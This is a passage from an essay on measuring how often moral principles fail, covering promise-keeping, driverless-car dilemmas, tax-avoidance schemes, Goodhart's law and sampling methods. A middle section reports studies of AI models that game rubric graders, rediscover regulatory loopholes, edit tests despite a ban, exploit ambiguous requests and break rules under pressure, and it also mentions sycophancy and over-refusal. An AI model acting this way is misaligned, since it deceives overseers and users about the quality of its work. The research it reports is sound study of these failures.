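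In other cases the flaw is confined to the kind of situation where we found it. "Keep your promises" fails at the pond because a child will die if the woman keeps walking. An ordinary coffee appointment involves no such danger, not even a milder one that people might have overlooked. Finding the pond case therefore gives no reason to raise the estimate of one failure in 10,000.

Stoner and Swartwood also warn against misusing the ticking time bomb example, in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb in time and save many innocent people. They think the example can show that hardly anyone believes, on reflection, that torture is always wrong in principle. But they call it a gross abuse of the example to conclude that real governments should have torture available to them. The example stipulates that torture will work, whereas real interrogators may have the wrong prisoner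 or get a false answer. A government that permits torture in emergencies also has to decide who may declare one.

Bob's car and the bomb each refute a universal claim, but neither example establishes what anyone should do in an ordinary case. It is consistent to let Bob's car influence household budgets while keeping the bomb out of government policy, because the ordinary practices differ in what else supports them. Someone whose only reason for giving nothing is that large sacrifices are never a duty has lost that reason, but a government that bans torture can give up the claim that torture is wrong in every conceivable situation and still have excellent reasons for the ban.

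### Ways to keep a principle that has exceptions

Few people want to give up "keep your promises" because of the pond case. They can keep it as a decision procedure, as Hare did, and stop claiming that it is always right. Philosophers who want to keep it as a truth about morality have to revise it.

Ross's *prima facie* duty is one such change. The pond is not a counterexample to it, because the woman's promise still counts for something, so she owes her friend an explanation. To refute Ross, a critic needs a case in which a promise counts for nothing. A promise to help a friend commit a murder may be one. To count failures of this principle, we therefore have to ask the judge how much the promise counts, if at all, instead of what the person should do. The judge could find no failures in 10,000 cases even though the plain principle fails in one of them. But anyone who hopes to use Ross's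 principle as a guide also needs to know how often duties conflict, because the principle doesn't settle what to do in those cases.

A second approach is to write the exceptions into the principle. Thomson discusses an example that starts with the principle that "killing five is worse than killing one". Suppose the surgeon's five patients need organs because the surgeon poisoned them to inherit their money, and now repents. If they die, the surgeon will have killed five people, whereas operating on the young man would mean killing only one. The operation still seems plainly wrong. Thomson prefers to keep the principle and deny that it settles what the surgeon may do, since an act can be less bad than another and still be impermissible.

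Thomson also considers a narrower principle, that someone choosing between an act here and now that would kill five and an act here and now that would kill one ought, other things being equal, to choose the second. This covers the trolley driver but not the surgeon, who gave the poison months ago. Thomson doesn't object to the narrower principle but asks why the present tense should matter so much. That seems the right kind of question to ask about any hedge. If it has a good answer, we have learned something about morality from the counterexample. Otherwise, the hedge may be just a list of cases in which the old principle was wrong.

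Some moral principles may never have been meant as universal. *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), a course handout on one of Thomson's earlier papers, describes two husbands who want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert sees his wife pour it into her own cup by mistake and lets her die, although he has the antidote. Bert seems no better than Alfred, and some philosophers concluded that killing is no worse than letting die. Thomson thought this a bad argument, because people who say that killing is worse can't mean that it is worse in every possible pair of otherwise similar acts. One counterexample would refute that universal claim, but not a looser one. The looser claim is harder to use, because it doesn't specify which cases it covers.

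Hedging also changes what a failure rate measures. The plain promise principle gives a verdict in all 10,000 cases and fails in one. With the exception "unless somebody's life is in danger", it might fail in none and give no verdict in two. With "unless something more important comes up", it never fails, but it may give no clear verdict in a thousand cases, because people must first decide what is more important. (These figures are invented too.) Each hedge removes the verdict from some cases where the principle failed, and usually from some where it was correct. So a failure rate for a hedged principle should be reported with the share of cases in which the principle gives no verdict.

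The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further with *particularism*, the view that morality doesn't depend on exceptionless principles at all, not even ones like Ross's about what always counts in favour of an act. He argues that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, I have no reason at all to return it to you, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason to return it to the library.

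A critic can answer that the principle was badly stated, and that what matters is returning things to people entitled to them. Dancy would expect exceptions to that as well. The disagreement is partly about whether revision can ever produce a principle without exceptions, and no single example can settle that.

A particularist expects every moral rule to have exceptions, so finding one doesn't show whether the rule is good or bad. Particularists can still use rules of thumb, but to choose between them they would need to know how often and how badly each one misleads people. Failure rates therefore matter more on this view than on one that holds that some principles have no exceptions.

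### "It almost never happens": driverless cars

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have argued about whether rare cases matter for self-driving cars. Suppose a car can't avoid a crash and must hit either five pedestrians or a barrier, which would kill its passenger. Researchers at MIT collected people's answers to many such dilemmas, including some that required choosing between a homeless man and an executive. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, replied that there is no evidence that human drivers ever face an instant choice between two deaths with no alternative. They added that a car probably couldn't detect anyone's profession, and that preparing cars for such choices would not make them safer. In a later paper, *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues called the arguments for worrying about these dilemmas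 "too contrived to be of practical use".

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) explains why the dilemmas should be so rare. The driver must see the collision coming early enough to consider another path. There must be exactly one such path, it must also lead to a fatal collision, and the driver must still have time to steer into it. A self-driving car reacts faster than a person, but that also gives it more chances to avoid the crash. Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023) reports two related arguments. Johannes Himmelreich thinks that a car going fast enough to face such a dilemma will lack the time and control to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that if a car is working properly and can't stop in time, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

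These are good reasons to expect a very low rate, but they aren't a measurement. The World Economic Forum's article relies on the absence of such collisions from the news and court decisions, and a journalist or judge may never learn what other paths a driver had. Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles in California, dating from October 2014 to March 2026. Rear-end crashes were the largest group, with 266 reports. Sorting crashes by type helps show what ordinarily goes wrong on the road, but it doesn't show how many crashes involved a choice between victims.

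Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that even if self-driving cars never encounter a trolley case, it doesn't follow that trolley cases are irrelevant to how the cars should behave. That conclusion needs the further premise that a kind of case is relevant only if cars will actually encounter it, which Keeling thinks is false. He compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well enough to be useful.

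To illustrate how trolley cases can be useful, Keeling discusses a remark by De Freitas and colleagues that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. He takes this to mean that harm is the only thing that matters morally in how a car behaves. If so, the transplant surgeon should operate. He also gives a driving example, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. The car can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who will die. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake. If he is right, harm isn't the only thing that matters, because it also matters whether the car kills someone or lets people die.

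This is a sound way to attack the claim that only harm matters, but De Freitas and colleagues may never have made that claim. An engineer can treat avoiding harm as the main goal of a braking system without holding any view about surgeons. Keeling agrees that trolley cases won't help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm, and compares complaining about this to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. To that extent, De Freitas and colleagues are choosing what to work on, while Keeling is testing a claim about what makes a car's behaviour right.

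The gas comparison also needs care. Engineers know roughly when a real gas behaves like an ideal one and can measure how far it departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody has a similar way to measure how far real moral cases depart from simplified ones. Keeling answers that we should expect a feature to matter in real collisions as it does in simplified ones unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Nyholm lists some possible reasons: real designers deal with risks rather than certain outcomes, they and their companies may be legally responsible for the result, and one of the people in danger may have caused the danger by driving recklessly.

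Keeling's reply about risk starts from the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which a car would give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability and choose the action with the highest total. Trolley cases bear only on the values, and the probabilities have to come from sensors and traffic data. Suppose that braking leaves a 60% chance that the motorcyclist kills three pedestrians, and that accelerating is certain to kill the motorcyclist and nobody else. Braking then leads to 1.8 deaths on average and accelerating to one, so a car that counted only deaths would accelerate. But if killing someone is twice as bad as letting someone die, the expected harm is 2 from accelerating and 1.8 from braking, so the car should brake. The numbers are invented, but they show how a verdict about an idealised case could change a decision in an uncertain one.

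Whether a flaw changes many decisions depends again on which features the ordinary cases share. The distinction between killing and letting die may seldom matter in traffic, because a car affects other people mostly by exposing them to risks from its own movement. If so, this flaw in a harm-only principle would affect nearly as few decisions as the flaw that the pond case reveals in promise-keeping. Other flaws would affect many more. Nyholm recalls that at the Paris motor show in 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners. Taken literally, that principle would require a car to kill a child to spare its owner a bruise. The car may never face that choice, but it will constantly have to decide how sharply to brake near a crossing, or how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way, and the same preference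 for the owner would affect all of those decisions. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that such an imbalance in the software will lead to additional crashes.

The low rate is a better argument when the question is what a car should do in an emergency. A car that can't stop will do something, even if its designers never thought about the situation, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the machine needs some response if such cases are even possible. One response is to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane, though this rule may well have exceptions. In one possible exception, which Keeling takes from earlier writers, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a narrow bridge and the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. A sound example of that kind would show that braking isn't always right, but not that a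 more complicated rule would be safer, since software that checks for reasons to swerve will sometimes swerve when it shouldn't. To choose between the rules, designers need to know how often each one goes wrong, and how badly. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* therefore proposes changing the premises of the dilemmas and using the new versions to test a car's common sense as part of testing it on the rules of the road.

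## The case for testing a principle against those who will exploit it

People can find out which principle someone follows and arrange situations to their own advantage, whereas a bus that swerves on a narrow bridge does so whatever rule the oncoming driver follows.

Suppose the woman who keeps every promise checks the accounts at work, and a colleague is stealing from clients. Before she finds the missing money, he asks her to promise not to repeat what he is about to say. She agrees, and he tells her about the theft. "Keep your promises" now wrongly requires her to stay silent while clients lose their savings. At the invented rate of one failure in 10,000 promise decisions, she would rarely meet a case where the principle fails. If she makes ten such decisions a day and the colleague plays this trick on her every week, she meets one failure in roughly every 70 decisions, about 140 times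 as often. The set of failures, F, is the same as before, but the colleague has changed which cases she meets.

A third view is that we should test a principle against the people and machines that will exploit it. The natural failure rate measures how often the principle fails before anyone has a reason to look for its gaps. Once somebody gains by satisfying its wording, the cases that arise are no longer a natural sample, so that rate is a poor forecast of future failures.

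### People who look for gaps

The person who exploits a principle may be the one who holds it, because people bend their moral thinking to suit themselves, which Hare called "cooking" it. Someone who allows himself to lie "whenever it does more good than harm" will keep deciding that his lies qualify. The principle may give the right verdict on every one of those lies, and he misapplies it. Cooking is a failure to follow a principle, and Hare's remedy was to hold simple principles firmly.

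People can obey the wording of a firm principle and still act wrongly. Suppose a man who never says anything false is selling a car with a failing gearbox. When a buyer asks about the gearbox, he replies that it gave him no trouble on his drive to Scotland, and doesn't mention that the drive was nine years ago. He has obeyed "never say anything false", but misleading the buyer was wrong, so the principle fails in this case. The more strictly he follows the wording, the more reason he has to look for true statements that mislead.

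Tax rules are not moral principles, but they show this process well because their wording is public and a lot of money depends on it. In Britain, people who withdrew money early from certain life-insurance policies paid tax on a gain calculated by a formula. In the first year, the formula treated only a twentieth of a premium as a return of the holder's own money. Somebody who paid in £100,000 and took it all out that year would therefore have a "gain" of £95,000 without making any profit. When the policy ended, its owner could claim a deduction to correct for this, even if the earlier gain had belonged to somebody else.

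A scheme called Ships 2 exploited that last feature. The High Court judgment by Proudman (2009), in *Mayes v HM Revenue & Customs*, sets out the steps. A Jersey resident bought two bundles of policies in April 2002, with single premiums of £5,000, and later transferred them to a Luxembourg company. On 7 March 2003 the company paid in £375,000 for each policy in one bundle and £50,000 for each policy in the other. It withdrew all of this money 24 days later. The formula produced a huge gain, but the company paid no UK tax on it because it was not a UK taxpayer. The policies then passed through a partnership to David Mayes, a UK taxpayer. He cashed them in and claimed a deduction of £1.8 million, according to the law firm RPC.

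The tax authority, HMRC, argued that the court should ignore the payment and the withdrawal because they cancelled each other out. Proudman disagreed. The company had really paid premiums and withdrawn them, and she could find no purpose in the legislation that excluded circular payments. The legislation taxed the results of a formula, which depended little on who had actually gained or lost. She also imagined a wife on a lower tax rate who withdraws money from her policy and then transfers the policy to her husband so that he can have the deduction. That is also planned to save tax, but it is hard to see which step a court could ignore. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in April 2011. A summary of its ruling, *Revenue and Customs v Mayes*, gives the principle that interpreting a statute by its purpose may not always remove its gaps.

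A survey of ordinary policyholders would probably never have found a case like this one, because hardly anybody has a reason to put hundreds of thousands of pounds into a policy and take it out before the end of the month. But the designers of Ships 2 had a reason, and once they had discovered the gap they could market it to anyone with a large enough tax bill.

According to Hansard (2011), the official record of Parliament, the government had already asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, to study whether a general rule against avoidance would help. Dixon (2013) writes in *The United Kingdom's General Anti-Abuse Rule in Tax* that Aaronson's recommendation was uncertain until the Court of Appeal ruled in Mayes. Dixon doubts that the ruling made a new rule necessary, since HMRC was winning most of its important cases, and thinks the public had become less tolerant of gaps between real income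 and taxed income.

Parliament enacted the rule in the Finance Act 2013. It lets officials cancel the tax advantage from any arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", rather than from a list of forbidden schemes. The factors to consider are whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the arrangement is meant to exploit shortcomings in the law. The rule can therefore be used against people who look for gaps in the law, even gaps Parliament did not foresee.

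### Machines and Goodhart's law

Machines can look for gaps too. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) report in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that a language model, when asked for tax strategies, identified an apparently new way to reduce US tax. A machine can also exploit a gap that nobody asked it to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scoring system that rewards long answers without properly checking whether they are correct. Any process that favours high-scoring answers will then tend to produce longer ones, even if nothing in it represents the flaw.

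This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Each involves a goal, G, and a proxy, M, which people can observe and use in place of the goal. With a moral principle, the goal is to act rightly and the proxy is whatever people look at to apply the principle.

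*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose a donor always gives to the charity with the highest estimate of lives saved per million pounds, and each estimate is the true figure plus some error. The charity at the top is probably good, but its estimate is probably too high as well. If the true figures and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then

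expected G = M × V(G) / (V(G) + V(error))

where V is the variance and both G and M are measured from the average charity. If the two variances are equal, a charity with an estimate 40 lives above average will save about 20 more than average. The donor has still chosen well. Things can be worse if enormous errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true differences, the relationship can reverse at the top, so that among the highest estimates a higher one goes with fewer lives saved.

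*Extremal* Goodhart happens when somebody pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it was a good guide. "Reduce your patients' pain as much as you can" is sensible advice to a nurse choosing between ordinary doses, but taken to the limit it would keep every patient unconscious. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs avoid this problem and that optimising too hard causes it, so some proposals, such as quantilizers, limit how hard a system optimises.

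In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a parent notices that children who regret hurting someone usually say sorry, so the parent makes a child say it. The child says sorry, but being told to hasn't made the child regret anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves somebody else with different aims. If passers-by follow the principle "give to whoever looks worst off", a gang can send healthy children out to beg in bandages. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward. Ships 2 worked in much the same way, because its designers changed the country in which the owner pays tax, which ordinary policyholders seldom do.

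*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether a proxy becomes harmful under pressure depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so people need to test a proxy under the pressure it will face.

### Written standards under pressure

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used about 12,500 medical questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. One language model answered the questions, and another graded its answers against the rubrics. Training adjusted the first model to earn higher grades. A panel of three stronger models that played no part in the training checked the results.

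A grade can be wrong because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself favours the worse answer. Only the second kind of error resembles a principle leading to the wrong verdict, but both kinds got worse under pressure.

Before training, a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. Of the criteria that the grader newly began to credit during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% near the start and 65% by the end. These two percentages exclude criteria the grader already credited, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with the 82.9%. On a separate medical test, the model being trained improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that improvement by step 450, while its grades kept rising.

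A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer mistakes, and its share of wrongly credited new criteria stayed between 15% and 21%. But it did not fix the rubrics themselves. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%, so the two sets of verdicts must have conflicted on at least 64% of questions. Because this rate arose under optimisation, it does not measure how often the rubrics fail naturally.

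The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also much longer, less accurate and less relevant. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance may explain the result, but they haven't shown that it does. The explanation is plausible because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could be misleading or tedious. Many moral principles likewise require something without ruling out bad ways of doing it. For example, a doctor can follow "Tell your patients the risks" by listing forty risks in no particular order.

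Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment closer to the tax case. They built 72 simulated settings with written regulations. For 32 of these, they took real rules whose loopholes the authorities had since closed, and removed the fixes. They showed a model the rules and how outcomes were scored, then rewarded it in training for plans that scored well, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each time it exploited one, their system added a rule to close it and training continued.

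In the 32 historical settings, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes on average, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of them. An AI judge decided what counted as a match and agreed with people on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Without any training, the same model found 53.75% of the loopholes in the same number of attempts. So repeated attempts to score well were enough to find more than half of the known loopholes, and training added some more. The experiment doesn't show how often the original rules went wrong for people who weren't optimising anything.

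### An adversary, an optimiser and a reporter

The thieving colleague is an adversary of "keep your promises" because he wants it to fail, since its failure protects him. The designers of Ships 2 were adversaries of the tax rule in the same sense, because their product was worthless unless the rule allowed a deduction for a loss that nobody had suffered.

An optimiser can cause failures even when its objective doesn't reward them. For example, a delivery company's software might set the times that drivers promise to customers, and score higher for earlier times that drivers then meet. It may learn to offer times that drivers can meet only by speeding past schools. Drivers will then often face situations where keeping a promise is wrong. The danger to children doesn't raise the software's score, which would be just as high if the roads were empty.

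Reporters and philosophers may also pick out striking failures. Hare complained of "philosophers with axes to grind" who dream up unusual cases. If a newspaper tells five million readers about somebody who kept an appointment while a child drowned, the principle has still failed only once. In the notation used earlier, the reporter creates a distribution S of selected cases without changing the natural distribution D. By contrast, the colleague and the delivery software change which cases people actually meet, so the principle fails in a larger share of real decisions. Researchers who run automated audits of AI models, like the reporter, leave D unchanged as long as their cases stay in the laboratory.

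Reporters can still affect events, but only if somebody else acts on what they read. Readers may give up a good principle, as Hare feared, or may learn to use a tax loophole from a detailed account of it.

The difference between an adversary and an indifferent optimiser matters for prevention. The delivery company can deduct points for speeding and the software has no motive to resist, whereas the colleague will look for another way to keep the woman quiet. Correcting an optimiser may still take many attempts. Liu and colleagues found that closing one loophole redirected the training towards subtler ones, and that the process did not stabilise.

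### What it costs to prepare for exploiters

Most people who follow a moral principle aren't trying to exploit it, and nor are most of the people they deal with. That is a good reason not to treat the rate under attack as the rate in ordinary life, but a few exploiters can still produce most of the failures. If exploiters set up a share *a* of all decisions, and the principle fails in a share *q* of those, the overall failure rate is

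(1 − a) × p + a × q

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, q is 60% and exploiters set up one decision in 1,000. The overall failure rate is then about 7 in 10,000, and exploiters cause six of those seven failures. Their share is also likely to grow as they have more to gain. A child who keeps promises to school friends has little that anyone would work that hard to get, so Hare's test is usually good enough for the principles parents teach, but not for a tax code or a rule in an AI system that strangers can probe as often as they like.

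Guarding against exploiters may also do more harm than the exploiters would. The woman in accounts could refuse ever to promise secrecy. Her colleague could then no longer use a promise to keep her quiet, but a friend who wanted to talk about an illness couldn't confide in her either. She would do better to tell people that her promises of secrecy don't cover crimes, since her honest friends would lose almost nothing.

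Aaronson faced the same difficulty with tax. According to Tax Journal, he concluded that existing tools could not deal with some of the most extreme schemes, but that a broad rule would risk undermining responsible tax planning. A broad rule would also have required a way for people to get their plans cleared in advance, so he recommended a narrower one. Macfarlanes, a law firm with an interest in the matter, objected in *The GAAR* that even the rule Parliament was about to enact was too broad, because a test based on reasonableness would make normal planning uncertain. Dixon gives this concern little weight, since British businesses already live with vague law on negligence, contracts and workplace safety. He is probably right that they could cope with more uncertainty about tax. But that uncertainty would also affect people who never meant to exploit anything, so it has to count against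 a broader rule.

A similar problem can arise with AI models. A principle of never helping anyone get round a rule would stop some cheats, but it would also stop a doctor who needs to exceed the standard dose because a patient's rare genetic condition makes that dose useless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives this example and reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. There are other defences besides making a rule stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at random during training, which makes it harder for a model to cater to a fixed list.

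Perhaps an agent that cares about a principle's purpose won't look for its gaps. A seller who wants buyers to know the truth has no use for a misleading story about Scotland. Some evidence from AI agents supports this. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to write programs when a test contradicted the written specification, and some of them cheated to pass the test. With one added sentence making clear which had priority, no agent cheated in 280 attempts. At least some apparent exploitation may therefore come from unclear instructions, which are easy to fix.

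But a model may understand the purpose of a request and still not act on it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with users' requests. A user then asked for "some" of them. An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, always recognised that the user wanted more than one, yet in 318 of 480 trials it handed over exactly one. Asking a model what a request means is therefore a poor test of how it will behave when it has another goal. The result doesn't show that models exploit people by nature, because this one was told to keep the objects.

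*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found something similar with regulations. Most models complied fully with a strictly worded rule when they had no other incentive, but they complied much less under pressure from managers or colleagues. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. The models disobeyed rules that may themselves have been fine, but their disobedience makes it risky to rely on an agent's respect for a rule to make up for gaps in its wording. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one agent that edited a test despite a ban reasoned that the ban might be meant for "the normal case". The paper likens this to the sociologist David Matza's concept of drift, in which offenders accept a rule in general but treat their own situation as an exception.

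The purpose also has to be definite enough to settle the matter. Proudman looked for a purpose in the insurance rules and found only a formula. A definite purpose is hardly easier to find for promise-keeping. If its purpose is to let people rely on one another, the thieving colleague can reply that he is relying on the woman's silence. To answer him, she needs a view about which kinds of reliance deserve protection, and "keep your promises" doesn't include one.

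## Measuring the failure rate in ordinary situations by sampling

The figure of one failure in 10,000 promise decisions is invented. To measure the real rate, researchers would have to collect promise decisions from ordinary life, most of them routine, and count those in which keeping the promise would have been wrong. Auditors do something similar when they pull invoices at random and count the errors, though errors in invoices are usually easier to identify.

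### Drawing the cases

The researchers first have to state which decisions they are studying. Suppose they choose every occasion in one year on which an adult in Leeds decides whether to keep a promise. They then need to sample these occasions without regard to how difficult each decision was. They could text volunteers at random times and ask about every promise they had kept or broken in the past hour. If the message instead asked for "a promise you had to think about", people would leave out the many promises they kept without thinking, and the measured failure rate would be far too high.

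Each answer needs enough detail for researchers to apply the principle and for a judge to disagree with the result. The researchers choose a reading of the principle in advance and record the verdict that follows from it. On Ross's reading, for example, a promise to send the vicar a piano for a concert lapses if the concert is cancelled. If researchers chose between that reading and the literal one after hearing from the judge, they could explain away almost any failure.

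The judge reads the same description and decides what the person ought to do, without seeing the principle, what it implies in this case, or what the person did. A judge who knows that "keep your promises" is being tested may look for exceptions or try to protect the rule. A judge who learns that breaking the promise ended a friendship may be swayed by the outcome.

Finally, the researchers report how many failures they found in how many cases, with an interval of true rates that fit that result reasonably well. They also report how often the principle gave no verdict and how often the judge couldn't decide.

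### Which decisions to count

Suppose an adult makes 200 decisions a day, ten of them concern promises, and the principle fails in one promise decision in 10,000. Its failure rate across all decisions is then one in 200,000, because only one decision in 20 concerns a promise.

Now suppose the researchers count only promise decisions but weight each one by what is at stake. They give an ordinary appointment a weight of 1 and the drowning child a weight of 5,000. The weighted failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the total weight of all the cases, so for 10,000 promise decisions it is

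5,000 / (9,999 + 5,000) ≈ 33%

All of these rates describe the same person and the same failure. The rate for all decisions is the least informative, because decisions about lunch dilute it just as uneventful journeys diluted the seat-belt figure. A parent can use the unweighted rate for promise decisions to see how often a child who keeps every promise will go wrong. The weighted rate is more useful to someone worried about disasters, but it depends heavily on the weights. It would be under 5% if the drowning child had a weight of 500.

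A weighted rate is also harder to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 promise decisions has about a 90% chance of missing the pond case, and the estimated weighted rate would then be zero. The researchers can sample high-stakes decisions more often and correct for the oversampling, but only if they can identify those decisions before a judge looks at them.

A measured failure rate can depend heavily on the population sampled. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used an automatic classifier to measure how often Claude models were sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with or praised people too readily. In 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, the rate was 9% overall, but 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about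 a third of the sycophantic ones. These are failures of a model rather than a principle, but a principle's failure rate can vary between populations in the same way.

Anthropic started with a random sample of one million conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. The filtering also changed the population from conversations to users, so someone who consults Claude every evening counts only once instead of having many chances to appear.

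### Reports from phones and forums

Psychologists already sample moral experiences from everyday life. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) contacted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones at five random times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 replies, 28.9% described such an act. About half of the acts concerned care or harm, and about an eighth honesty.

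This method, called experience sampling, comes close to drawing cases without regard to difficulty, at least between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., when the signals went out. But Hofmann and colleagues sampled acts that people noticed as moral or immoral, so someone who turned up for coffee as promised might well have answered "none of the above". A short note about an act also leaves out much of what a case should include, such as what else the person could have done. Hofmann and colleagues showed people's descriptions to 249 independent judges, who rated how right or wrong the acts were. A study of promises could use judges similarly if it asked for fuller descriptions and hid from the judges what the person did.

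People also choose what to report. *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014) found that they were about three times as likely to report a moral act of their own as an immoral one. Bollich et al. (2015) argue that self-reports are an inadequate substitute for measuring moral behaviour. This matters less to researchers who only want to collect situations, since they don't need to know whether people behaved well in them. But someone who hides a broken promise also hides the situation in which they broke it, and that may be the sort of situation where the principle fails.

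Asking people less often may produce better descriptions. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* describes a study that contacts people once a day and asks about the past 24 hours, both to reduce the burden on them and to get richer reports. But by evening people have probably forgotten most of the promises they kept without thinking.

The largest collection comes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments. People labelled 5,090 posts using a list of 29 types of dilemma, and a language model trained on their labels labelled the rest. A post could belong to several types. About 9% of posts, or some 33,000, involved a broken promise. On average, 31% of the verdicts went against the writer, with more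 weight given to comments that had more votes from other users.

The share of broken-promise posts in which commenters cleared the writer would overestimate how often "keep your promises" fails, because people post when they are in doubt. Suppose a million promise decisions include 100 failures, and people write to the forum about 200 of the million, including 80 of the failures. The failure rate is then 40% on the forum but 0.01% across all million decisions. Difficult cases are overrepresented on the forum even though nobody searched for counterexamples.

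Yudkin and colleagues checked their results on 510 people chosen to resemble the US population. The types of dilemma that were common on the forum also tended to be common in this group, with a correlation of 0.73. This is good evidence that the forum reflects more than the concerns of Reddit users, 44% of whom are under 30. But the survey also selected for situations people had doubts about, because it asked for an experience that made them worry about being in the wrong. The researchers point out that their data also leave out severe and bizarre cases, and may not reflect life in more collectivist societies.

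The forum's verdicts also have weaknesses, since commenters hear only the writer's side and can read one another's answers before voting. The collection would still be valuable for finding out what kinds of exception ordinary promises have, but not for finding out how rare those exceptions are.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose researchers manage to draw 1,000 promise decisions properly and find no failures. The principle may still fail sometimes, so the question is how high p could be without making this result surprising. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample, we solve

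(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of operations. They said it applies to samples of more than 30. Drug companies also use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

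For the promise principle, 1,000 cases without a failure show only that p is probably below 0.3%, a limit thirty times the invented rate. If p were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures more than a third of the time. Researchers would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

If the failure rate p is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 contains three failures on average and has none only about 5% of the time. With exactly three failures, the estimate would be 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. Showing convincingly that p is below 1 in 10,000 requires either a true rate well below that or a much larger sample.

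The limit is a worst case, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to label a drug's side effects can make some of them look more common than they are. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best guess for a sample of n with no failures. For 1,000 promises this gives 0.04%, well below the 0.3% limit.

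The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and several reports from one person usually aren't. A paramedic might report several clashes between promises and emergencies in three days, while an accountant reports none in a year. Hofmann's participants sent between ten and eleven replies each. With m replies per person and a correlation of r between replies from the same person, a sample of n is worth only about

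n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent replies. If r were 0.1, the 13,240 replies would be worth about 6,800, so the upper limit after a clean result would nearly double.

A reassuring overall figure may also be weak evidence about particular groups. If only 50 of the 1,000 clean cases came from ambulance crews, the upper limit on the failure rate for ambulance crews is 6%. When failures are this rare, even occasional mistakes by the judge matter. A judge who wrongly reports a failure in one case in 1,000 would add about thirty false failures to the three real ones in a sample of 30,000.
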